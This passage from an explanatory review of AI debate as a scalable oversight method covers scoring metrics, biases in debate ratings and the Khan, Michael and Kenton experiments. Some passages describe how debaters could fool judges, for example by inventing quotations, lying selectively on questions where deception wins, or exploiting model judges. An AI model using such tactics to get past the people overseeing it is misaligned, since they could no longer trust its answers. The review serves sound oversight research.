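The truth advantage also measures how much a model gains by defending the truth when it can choose its answer. With an advantage of 200 points, a debater facing a copy of itself wins 76% of the time if it picks the correct answer and 24% if it picks the incorrect one. With an advantage of zero, it has no reason to prefer either answer. In Irving and colleagues' original design, a model would learn honesty from this difference in win rates. When an experimenter assigns the sides, the debater can't choose the one that wins more often, and training rewards it for getting better at arguing both.

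Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose comparing all oversight methods by this incentive. They call their measure the agent score difference. The experimenter runs a method once with a model arguing for the true answer and records p_T, the probability that the judge then gives to the true answer. In another run, the model argues for the false answer, and the experimenter records p_F, the probability that the judge gives to the false one. Then

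agent score difference = log p_T − log p_F.

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because the judge heard different arguments in the two runs.

In a simultaneous debate between copies of one model, the opponent always takes the other answer, so the judge reads the same transcript whether the agent argues for the correct or the incorrect answer. The probabilities that the judge gives to the agent's answer in these two runs therefore add up to one, and the agent score difference is the logarithm of the odds that the judge gives to the correct answer. The truth advantage is also a logarithm of odds, but measured in rating points. On a single question, if the judge picks each answer as often as its stated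 probabilities suggest, one unit of agent score difference equals about 174 rating points, so a truth advantage of 200 points equals a score difference of 1.15.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly pick correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time when it could choose which answer to defend on a sample of grade-school math problems. OpenTrust would therefore look more accurate than most methods with a weak judge, although it provides no oversight. Its agent score difference is zero because the judge believes false answers as readily as true ones.

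They also object that the usual baselines, direct answering in hidden-text tasks and consultancy with random sides, are too easy to beat. With the agent score difference, direct answering becomes a meaningful baseline, since a judge who ignores all arguments rewards a model for taking whichever answer the judge already favored. In a small trial with 100 math problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, simultaneous debate scored about 1.4, direct answering 1.2 and consultancy between 0.3 and 0.4. (These scores use a squared-error version of the measure, which avoids infinite values when a probability is zero.)

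OpenTrust is a good reason not to compare methods by accuracy when models choose their own answers. It is a much weaker objection when sides are assigned, because one debater always defends the incorrect answer and no judge can be accurate by trusting everyone. The incentive and the accuracy also come from the same verdicts.

Accuracy also measures how often a verdict would be wrong if a developer used it as a label, which the incentive measure doesn't. The logarithmic version can be quite misleading about this. If a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 99% on one question and 40% on another, the average agent score difference is 2.1, even though the judge picked the wrong answer once. If a judge gives it 70% on both questions, the average difference is only 0.8, even though the judge was right both times. With squared errors, the two averages are almost the same.

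Accuracy needs a supplement when correct and incorrect answers aren't equally common. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies debates in which one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree. One proposer, Qwen3.5-122B, solves 74% of the coding problems alone. A judge who approved every solution at that success rate would be 74% accurate but would never catch an error. Elasky and colleagues therefore score the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and average the two scores, which would give this judge 0.42 out of 1. They add that approving a bad solution in training teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. Assigned-side debates avoid the imbalance because each has one correct and one incorrect answer.

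Measuring strength in self-play causes a problem for the expected agent score, the benchmark's counterpart to the aggregate rating. The score is a weighted average of log p_T and log p_F. Equal weights represent random assignment of sides. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also use weights that favor the higher-scoring side, since a model that responds to incentives would choose it more often. When a debater meets a copy of itself, the judge's confidence in the correct answer determines both probabilities, regardless of the debaters' skill. If that confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the expected score falls from −0.69 to −1.20 with equal weights but rises to −0.33 with their other weights at a standard setting. A correlation between expected score and score difference in self-play therefore can't establish that stronger debaters have more reason to be truthful. Cross-play ratings can, because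 they measure a debater against others.

An average can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. In the example with advantages of 600 and −200 points, the average incentive favors the truth, but on half the questions a debater who could choose a side would do better defending the false answer. A model that learned to recognize those questions could lie on them and be truthful on the rest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a method's worst score differences as well as its average, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could cause a serious failure.

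All of these measures use models that argue for falsehoods because they are prompted to. Kenton and colleagues point out that honesty training may have made their debaters worse at arguing the false side, which would make the truth advantage look larger than it would be for a model with no reluctance to argue for falsehoods. A truth advantage measured before debate training shows which side the incentive initially favors, but training could change both ratings.

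## Faults in the ratings and how to detect them

Ratings are based on judges' verdicts, and a judge can pick a debater's answer for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its arguments. Some of these reasons help a debater equally on the true and false sides, which raises its aggregate rating without changing the judge's accuracy in self-play. On a plot of accuracy against rating, that debater's point lies too far to the right. Other faults change the judge's accuracy or make the debaters look more alike than they are.

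### Longer arguments

When Khan and colleagues tested critique-and-refinement, debaters that rewrote their arguments after a critique won more often. But the new arguments were often much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the revisions or the extra length had persuaded the judge. To test the effect of length, they held a small Swiss tournament in which the prompts asked Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, ratings rose with the word count.

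Some of that rise may be legitimate. A longer argument has room for more quotations, and a judge who hasn't read the story may be right to find the extra evidence convincing. Khan and colleagues call the preference for length a bias because their judges favored longer arguments even when they were worse, but the tournament results alone can't distinguish this bias from the effect of extra evidence. Either way, a debater could gain rating points by ignoring an instruction about length.

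To fix this, they asked for 100 words and discarded any argument shorter than 70 or longer than 150. If too few drafts passed, a program truncated an overlong one at the limit. The instruction alone wasn't enough because Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed close to the target. Kenton and colleagues put a 150-word limit in the prompt, which protects less well unless someone also checks the counts.

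Even the strict limits let one argument be twice as long as another. In the main tournament, debaters using critique-and-refinement still tended to write more than the rest but did worse than the best-of-N debaters, so length can't explain that result. Readers can check for length bias by comparing each debater's average word count with its rating.

### Verdicts that depend on position

A judge who reads the same arguments in the opposite order should reach the same verdict. The model judges that Khan and colleagues tested often reversed theirs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was the least consistent. The researchers expected reversals mainly in close cases, where the judge's confidence would be near 50%. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when it reversed itself, but in a quarter of its reversals it was more than 98% confident both times. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss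 many of these errors.

Khan and colleagues recommend double judging and Kenton and colleagues recommend a random answer order, partly because the two groups compared double judging with different alternatives. Kenton and colleagues asked Khan and colleagues about their single-order setup and report that it always put the correct answer first. Double judging therefore removed an error that Kenton and colleagues had already avoided by randomizing the order.

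Both methods stop position from favoring one debater, but neither can recover the verdict the judge would have reached on the arguments alone. Suppose position decides a quarter of a judge's verdicts. A debater that would otherwise win 76% of its debates then wins 69%, and its Elo lead shrinks from 200 points to 143. Accuracy in self-play falls in the same way. Position bias may therefore partly explain why the rating gaps in Khan and colleagues' tournament were smaller when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

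Judging each transcript twice, once with each answer first, also shows which verdicts change with the order. If each transcript is judged once, in a random order, the experimenter sees only how often the judge picked the first answer. That share can be close to half even for a badly biased judge, if it favors the first answer on some questions and the second on others. A compromise that takes fewer judgments is to randomize the order throughout and judge a sample of the transcripts twice.

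### Judges that ignore warnings about quotations

Khan and colleagues' judges also tended to believe quotations that the checking program had marked as unverified. A debater could therefore win debates, and raise its rating, with invented quotations.

Khan and colleagues edited finished transcripts to test whether the judge paid attention to which quotations were marked as verified. For 150 questions, they changed one side's verified quotations to unverified ones and had the judge decide again. With an early version of the judge's prompt, accuracy stayed about the same whichever side they altered, so the judge was ignoring the marks. After they made the instructions stricter, accuracy was high when the false side had the unverified quotations and low when the true side did, as it should be. The same method of changing one feature of a transcript and leaving the rest alone works for other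 suspected biases.

### Judges and debaters from the same family

Language models sometimes prefer their own text, and a judge might extend this preference to text from other models by the same developer. In self-play both debaters are the same model, so the preference cannot favor either side. In cross-play it could raise some debaters' ratings and lower others'.

Kenton and colleagues suspected this when both of their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability had led the researchers to expect. The evidence is weak because GPT-3.5 was the only one of the five debaters that didn't come from Google, and no judge from another developer rated the debaters. GPT-3.5 may simply have been poor at writing opening arguments.

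Khan and colleagues ran a better test, in which judge models from two developers read the same transcripts, and saw no clear sign of the preference. The table uses their published win rates to show how often GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 under each judge, first with a single draft each and then with best-of-16 for both.

| Judge | Single draft | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 58.2% | 53.5% |
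| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude 2.1 | 60.7% | 56.9% |

In both comparisons, Claude 2.1 favored Claude less than the other judges did, whereas a bias toward their own family should have made it favor Claude the most. The differences are small enough to be due to chance.

A judge's connection to the preference model seems to matter more. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 ranked fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged. Khan and colleagues attribute the higher rank to GPT-4-Turbo also being the preference model that selected the drafts.

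### Debaters that concede

Debaters trained to be honest sometimes concede when arguing the false side. Even occasional concessions visibly raise both judge accuracy and the truth advantage, although the case for the truth is no stronger.

Suppose a debater has a truth advantage of 100 points when it doesn't concede, which gives a judge accuracy of 64%. If it concedes in 10% of its debates on the false side, accuracy rises to 68% and the truth advantage to 128 points. But it wins only 48% of its debates against an otherwise identical debater that never concedes. An experimenter who chooses prompts to maximize accuracy will therefore tend to pick ones that make the debater concede. Maximizing the rating instead, as Khan and colleagues advise, tends to avoid this.

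Khan and colleagues give three reasons for using identical prompts on both sides. A deceptive prompt provoked confessions. Different prompts could also produce slight differences in style, from which a judge might learn to identify the false side. Finally, in self-play training, the two copies of the model should be playing the same game.

Concessions are sensitive to wording. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, consultants conceded on an additional 3% of the questions. Critique-and-refinement also made concessions more common, because a critic might demand evidence that doesn't exist for a wrong answer. The researchers reduced the problem by repeating the assigned answer, telling the debater not to concede, and letting it ignore criticism that would weaken its case.

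The choice of questions also affects the ratings. Long stories contain plenty of material that seems to support a tempting wrong answer. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, and similar collections, debaters often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own solutions, and changing the prompts didn't stop them.

Concessions can exaggerate or hide a link between rating and accuracy, depending on which debaters concede. If the stronger models concede more often, accuracy can rise with rating even though the true side argues no better. If the weaker models concede more often, the judge's accuracy in their debates is too high and a real trend may disappear. An experimenter can count each debater's concessions and recalculate accuracy without those debates. The recalculated figure will probably be somewhat too low, because it leaves out the questions on which the false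 side had least to say, so it is best to report both figures. Counting concessions won't detect a debater that argues the false side with less effort but doesn't concede. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with models trained only to be helpful.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Giving each debater a single rating puts them in order, but no order is right if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock, paper, scissors as the simplest example. All three moves receive the same Elo rating, so the ratings predict a 50% win rate for every pairing, although one move always beats the other.

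Elo requires rating gaps to add up, which gives a simple test. Elo ratings can reproduce all the win rates if and only if the gaps implied by those win rates sum to zero around every circle of three players, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. If each of three debaters beats the next in 60% of their debates, the gaps are about 70 points each and sum to about 211.

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to eight Go programs. Three of the programs formed a cycle, in which each tended to beat one of the others and lose to the other. The three were Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves).

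| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | Extended Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. The extended version gives each player a rating and two more numbers, *a* and *b*. When player 1 meets player 2, it adds *a*1*b*2 − *b*1*a*2 to the difference between their ratings, which is measured in the same logarithmic units. The added term changes sign when the players swap places, but it can be positive for A against B, B against C and C against A, so it can represent each of them beating the next. Extra numbers nearly always improve the fit to old results, so an experimenter should test the extended version on debates left out of the fit.

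Debaters could also form circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For example, a debater that attacks quotations might do well against an opponent who depends on them and badly against one who tells a simple story. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, nine sets of three debaters all met each other, and none forms a circle under any of the three judges. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the three gaps in a set, added around the circle, never total more than 28 points in either direction, about what chance would produce. But these nine are a small share of the 1,140 possible sets among 20 debaters, and seven of them consist entirely of versions of one model. Circles seem more likely among debaters with different styles, which the tournament hardly tested.

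*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as a mixture of consistent differences in strength and cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) emphasizes a milder failure, in which the players have a consistent order but the gaps between them aren't additive. The ranking is then still correct, but predictions of judge accuracy may be wrong because they depend on the size of the gaps.

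Circles also make ratings depend on who else is in the tournament. Suppose an exact copy of B joins the three debaters who each beat the next 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, a maximum-likelihood fit puts A 17 points above B and C 17 points below B, although all three had equal ratings before. A gains because it has another opponent it usually beats. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, 14 of the 20 debaters were versions of just two models. Having many versions of one model does no harm if the Elo formula fits well, and an experimenter can check whether it affects the ratings by refitting them with fewer versions of each model. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a more general solution called Nash averaging, which weights the players so that adding copies makes no difference.

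### How few verdicts can change a ranking

The largest experiments on the stability of model ratings use votes on ordinary answers rather than debates. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people vote for the better of two models' answers. The site fits ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, so its problems are relevant to debate tournaments.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Testing every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the leader. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written questions, were much more stable. Rankings from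 human judges were not consistently more or less fragile than those from model judges. The method can miss damaging sets of votes, so a ranking that passes may still be fragile.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding and reversing votes. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing five or reversing three changed the leader. In MT-bench's 3,355 votes, it took 92 removals or 46 reversals. These votes were deliberately chosen as the worst case, and changing 30 votes at random barely affected the overall ranking. When a model counted as overtaking another only if its whole confidence interval lay above the other's, overtaking took 13 times as many changes on average, so much of the fragility comes from treating a tiny lead as a real difference.

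The top of Khan and colleagues' ranking is just as close. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 beat the best-of-32 version by only about 12 verdicts out of 1,164, so reversing six would erase its lead. But the best-of-32 version ranked first overall when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Which of the two ranks first makes little difference to the link between debater strength and judge accuracy. A more useful test is to leave out each debater in turn, then each family of models, and check whether the trend holds.

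Ratings can also drift as a leaderboard gains models and votes. *CHARM* (2025) compares two versions of the Chatbot Arena ratings from different dates. One model gained 43 points and another 62, so the gap between them changed by only 19. When combining ratings from different dates, it is therefore better to compare the gaps between models than the ratings themselves.

Unreliable judges also make the ratings unstable. *am-ELO* (2025) estimates each annotator's ability along with the models' ratings, which in simulations helped identify annotators who voted abnormally. But the method uses only the votes, so it cannot detect a bias that all the annotators share.

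### Intervals and the number of debaters

Bootstrap intervals don't cover length bias, concessions or the choice of judge, all of which would remain in a tournament of any size.

Comparing two debaters by their intervals can also be misleading. All the intervals in Khan and colleagues' ratings share the reference debater's uncertainty, so two of them may overlap even when one debater is clearly stronger. Bootstrapping the difference between the two ratings avoids this problem.

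More debates make each rating more precise, but a precise estimate of the link between rating and accuracy also requires enough debaters. Kenton and colleagues had five, and with five points, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation stronger than 0.88, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters but only four underlying models, and the choice of model affected ratings more than anything else. If one model happens to be both persuasive and easy to judge, all of its versions will be too, and the 20 points will look like stronger evidence than they are. Random errors in the ratings, by contrast, usually make a real trend look flatter.

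### A checklist for reading a rating plot

A typical plot has one point per debater, with its aggregate rating along the bottom and judge accuracy or truth advantage up the side.

- Look for the judge, the reference debater and the scale (400 or 500 points).
- See whether the accuracy comes from questions that the experimenters didn't use for the ratings.
- Compare the word counts of the debaters on the left and right of the plot.
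- Find out how the experimenters ordered the answers and how often the verdict changed when they reversed them.
- If best-of-N produced some of the debaters, check whether the judge also selected the drafts. Look for ratings from a judge in another model family.
- Look for the number of concessions on the false side. If the truth advantage grows only because incorrect ratings fall, the debaters may be giving up.
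- Compare predicted and actual win rates for each pairing, and add up the gaps for any three debaters who all met.
- Check that there are intervals in both directions, and that the bootstrap drew whole questions or stories.
- Count the underlying models as well as the points. Then cover one model's points at a time and see whether the trend is still there.

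## Tests in which only the debaters can read the source text

The first evidence that judges become more accurate as debaters get stronger came from hidden-text tasks, in which debaters argue about a story that the judge hasn't read. Michael and colleagues tested human debaters on such a task in 2023, and Khan and colleagues later tested language models of varying strength.

### Human debaters

Michael and colleagues had people stand in for AI systems that could argue better than those available at the time. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, who took turns as debaters and judges on questions from QuALITY. The judge could question the debaters and chose when to stop, but each extra round lowered the judge's score.

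Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Some questions had ambiguous or mistaken answers, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would have scored about 92.5%. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about the project, Bowman said that after many months of work there might be little easy room for improvement on QuALITY.

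Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 argue before human judges, who were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. With students arguing instead, accuracy was six points higher in debate and six points lower in consultancy. If the students count as strong debaters and GPT-4 as a weak one, this fits the claim that the advantage of arguing for the truth grows with skill, but with so few debates neither difference was statistically significant.

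GPT-4 also differed from the students in ways other than overall skill. It often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time.

The judges' mistakes also hint at what greater skill would do. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the debater on the true side had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, a consultant on the false side had hidden the key evidence. Better debaters would miss important evidence less often, while better consultants would hide it more successfully. But each percentage is based on only about 25 mistakes, and neither measures how much a more skillful debater on the false side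 would gain.

### Model debaters of graded strength

Khan and colleagues tested the growth claim directly by comparing the ratings of their 20 model debaters with judge accuracy in self-play.

The table shows how accurate judges were with the help of GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, one of the two strongest debaters.

| Judge | Direct answering | Consultancy | Debate | Able to read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
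| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% or higher |

Debate therefore closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy when guessing and its accuracy when reading the story. Consultancy closed much less of it, although its transcripts had the same word limit.

The human results come from 21 people who judged 47 questions. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could also ask questions between rounds (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates. After reading a debate, they reported at least 75% confidence on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

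The human figure for direct answering is less comparable with the others. Khan and colleagues added that test later, with 24 different questions, because judges who had already read about a story could no longer answer without prior knowledge of it. The gain from 60% to 88% may therefore be partly due to the choice of questions.

In the tournament, debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the true answer than for the false one, and this truth advantage was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings. Judge accuracy on the 400 withheld questions also rose with aggregate rating. Khan and colleagues call this correlation strong, but their text doesn't give its size or the slope of the line. The 76% judge accuracy for their best debaters corresponds to a truth advantage of about 200 points.

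The debaters' use of quotations suggests why persuasiveness and judge accuracy rose together. GPT-4-Turbo quoted the story accurately more often than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo did. Within each model, versions with best-of-N or critique-and-refinement also used more verified quotations. Weaker debaters were more likely to repeat quotations or make them up. Winning in this setting depended partly on finding real evidence, and the story usually contains better evidence for the correct answer.

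### More persuasive consultants

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N and critique-and-refinement to make consultants more persuasive. As the consultants' win rate rose, judge accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so choosing among drafts could improve their arguments for incorrect answers more.

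This decline is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *c* be how often the judge believes a consultant who argues for the correct answer, and *f* how often the judge believes one who argues for the incorrect answer. With equal numbers of both,

win rate = (c + f)/2

judge accuracy = (c + 1 − f)/2 = c + 1/2 − win rate.

If the judge already believes nearly every consultant who argues for the correct answer, *c* can't rise much further. Any further rise in the win rate must then come from *f*, and accuracy falls by as much as the win rate rises. For example, if *c* stays at 90% while *f* rises from 60% to 80%, the win rate rises from 75% to 85% and accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. A consultant who always won would leave the judge with 50% accuracy, and Khan and colleagues added that point to their data when they fitted a line.

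Debate has no such ceiling effect. When a debater faces a copy of itself, one copy must lose, so a judge who becomes easier to persuade doesn't automatically become less accurate. Accuracy could have risen or fallen as the debaters improved, so its rise in debate is better evidence than its fall in consultancy.

Consultants are also wrong more often than a model in ordinary use would be. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied a more ordinary case, with 192 participants and questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. The participants knew the model was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The experiment included no rebuttals, so it doesn't test debate itself, but it suggests that hearing the other side may help less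 when the judge has good reason to trust the model.

### What the opponent adds

A consultant on the false side can quote passages that seem to support its answer and leave out the ones that refute it. If the judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Khan and colleagues read the explanations of all 161 wrong verdicts in their human test. In 74% of those from consultancy, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant on the false side. In debate, the opponent has also read the story and can supply that evidence without being asked.

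Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debates several times and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by four percentage points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Taking a majority removes random errors, but it can't help when a one-sided transcript keeps leading the judge to the same wrong answer.

The opponent can help the judge by presenting evidence for the other answer or by exposing flaws in an argument. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on exposing flaws. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that, at least for model judges, most of the benefit came from presenting evidence. When they ran debates of up to six rounds instead of the usual three, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. In the first round, neither debater has answered the other yet. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high but didn't improve,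 and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly.

They attribute this partly to debaters on the true side choosing poor quotations, which lets the false side recover in later rounds. Later rounds might be more useful if the debater found the right passages. Rebuttal may also matter more to human judges. In a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had ended the debate after the opening round, before either side could rebut the other.

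### Evidence and argument

Khan and colleagues also varied what the judge could read. GPT-4-Turbo debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both as usual in a third. In both debate and consultancy, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

Adding argument to quotations therefore helped the false side more than the true side. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because debates without them would be unnatural to read and unlike how people use language models. But the result conflicts with a simple reading of the main finding, that better argument leads to better verdicts. A debater that became better at selecting evidence would probably help the judge, but one that became better at explaining evidence away might gain as many wins while making the judge less accurate.

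The truth advantage also depends on a program that checks quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without it, a debater arguing for the false answer could invent a whole alternative story, and a judge who hadn't read the original could not tell. They expect useful debates on other subjects to need some equivalent, such as trusted sources in science or simulations in mathematics. An accurate quotation can still mislead, as the debate about Tangier showed.

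### Other model judges

All three model judges (GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo) became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of debater strength.

Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo did not help choose the best-of-N drafts, so the trend is unlikely to come only from GPT-4-Turbo judging drafts it had selected.

In a test in the other direction, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions, choose the drafts while GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge. Judge accuracy was lower than before and rose less clearly with debater strength.

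One possible reason is that the original trend depended partly on matching the drafts to the judge. But GPT-4-Base was also a poor preference model, with a strong tendency to favor one answer position over the other, so it may have picked weaker arguments. Khan and colleagues compared the new accuracies with the debaters' old ratings rather than running a new tournament. If the new drafts were less persuasive, the growth claim would predict lower accuracy. Ratings from new cross-play debates would have helped to separate these explanations.

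### Weaker debaters before human judges

The tournament used only model judges. To see whether debater strength also mattered to people, Khan and colleagues gave their human judges debates by two lower-rated debaters. The ratings below are averages across the three model judges.

| Debater | Rating | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 | 141 | 88% |
| Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 | 79 | Lower than with GPT-4-Turbo |
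| GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 | −60 | About the same as with Claude 2.1 |

Judges were less accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo than with GPT-4-Turbo, which supports the claim that accuracy rises with debater rating. But their accuracy was similar with the two weaker debaters, even though GPT-3.5-Turbo was rated 139 points below Claude 2.1, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. If accuracy rose steadily with rating, judges should have done noticeably worse with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

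Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models find different things persuasive, so human judges would have rated the debaters differently. That is plausible, but the two debaters could also differ in strength and still have the same truth advantage, which would make judges equally accurate with both. Having people judge debates between the two would help decide between these explanations by showing whether people also find Claude 2.1 much more persuasive, but Khan and colleagues didn't run that test.

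The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is also imperfect because the weaker debaters argued different questions. The difference is probably real, since people were less accurate with the weaker debaters than in any experiment with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. But the GPT-4 experiments don't clearly show that optimizing the debaters further made people more accurate. People were at least 86% accurate in the first, which used an earlier GPT-4 with a single draft, and 88% accurate in the final test, in which GPT-4-Turbo chose among 16 drafts. The prompts, word limits and questions changed between the experiments, so these results don't rule out a benefit.

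In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the true side had chosen its quotations poorly, and in 26% it had not answered its opponent adequately. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. As with Michael and colleagues' similar finding, the inference holds only if better debating helps the true side more than the false side.

### Twenty debaters from four models

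The underlying model predicted a debater's strength better than anything else. In the ranking averaged over all three judges, versions of GPT-4-Turbo took the top five places and the five versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo took the bottom five. Even when the best of 16 drafts was chosen, GPT-3.5-Turbo ranked below Claude 2.1 writing a single draft.

The overall trend is difficult to interpret because a more capable model may be both more persuasive and better at finding passages that support the truth. Judge accuracy would then rise from one model to the next even if making any single model more persuasive had no effect on it. A developer who trains one model to win debates needs to know how making that model more persuasive affects accuracy.

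Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness still went with higher judge accuracy when they looked only at best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. But this evidence covers a limited range of debater strength. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, best-of-16 rated roughly 110 Elo points higher than a single draft for Claude 2.1 and 70 points higher for GPT-4-Turbo, based on adding up the gaps implied by the published win rates.

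A trend is hard to measure over a range of only 70 rating points. If each additional rating point added half a point to the truth advantage, a gain of 70 rating points would raise accuracy from 70% to 74%. With 400 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance could easily hide the improvement or make it look twice as large. The best-of-N results are encouraging because they go in the same direction for both models, but they can't establish how quickly accuracy rises.

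Choosing among drafts also optimizes the debaters only mildly. In an online discussion of the paper, another researcher was surprised that Khan and colleagues had not trained the debaters. The team replied that best-of-N, with the judge choosing the drafts, roughly approximates moderate training, but that training could optimize the debaters much more strongly and produce a wider range of ratings. They also said they would not be surprised if debaters who knew they were facing a model judge found strange tactics that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

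### Did the abstract claim too much?

Khan and colleagues posted the paper in February 2024 and wrote in the original abstract that "debate consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions", without naming the task. In the same online discussion, a reader who liked the paper objected that this overstated the result. The experiments covered one collection of questions, and the judges lacked information but were otherwise about as capable as the debaters. Future supervisors may face models that reason better than they do. The reader also knew of failures on other tasks and thought the paper should be read as showing one case where debate works well.

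Another reader objected that people who read only the title, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, might take it as a general law about persuasion, and that "led" would have described the experiment more accurately. Others thought a short title could reasonably leave out such qualifications and that the abstract mattered more.

Khan and colleagues agreed that the abstract needed qualifying. In a later version, they name the QuALITY task and state that the judges are otherwise as capable as the debaters. They kept the title, and the abstract in the conference proceedings still has the broader wording.

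Before turning to QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on other tasks, and they report the failures in an appendix. They first had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself, with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of ten question sets, GPT-4 was less accurate as a judge than when it answered alone using the best method. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When Claude 2, a weaker model, judged debates between GPT-4 debaters, it did no better than when it answered alone. On difficult science questions, the debaters seemed to know too little to argue persuasively.

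Khan and colleagues suspected that the weaker judge was not good enough at weighing arguments. In the online discussion, they added that they had spent only a few weeks on these tests and didn't consider them strong evidence against debate. They proposed a harder test for later models, in which a much stronger debater would argue before a GPT-4 judge on questions that the debater could answer and the judge often couldn't. They said they would become less confident in debate if it didn't help in that test.

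All these experiments used models that are now old. Khan and colleagues collected their results between November 2023 and January 2024, and today's models are far more capable debaters than GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 2.1. The team acknowledged that they had found the link between debater ratings and judge accuracy only on QuALITY, and hoped others would look for it on other tasks.

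## Tests across many tasks, including those where nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine collections of questions, only three of which hide a text from the judge. They compared debater ratings with judge accuracy on the eight collections without images. In the six collections without a hidden text, the judge sees everything the debaters see. These six are closer to the problem debate is meant to solve, because a person supervising a more capable model may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to tell whether its reasoning is right.

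### Nine collections of questions

| Collection | Subject | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Short stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA, extractive version | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| GPQA | The same science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | Nothing |
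| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | Nothing |
| GSM8K | Grade-school math | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles with invented premises | Nothing |
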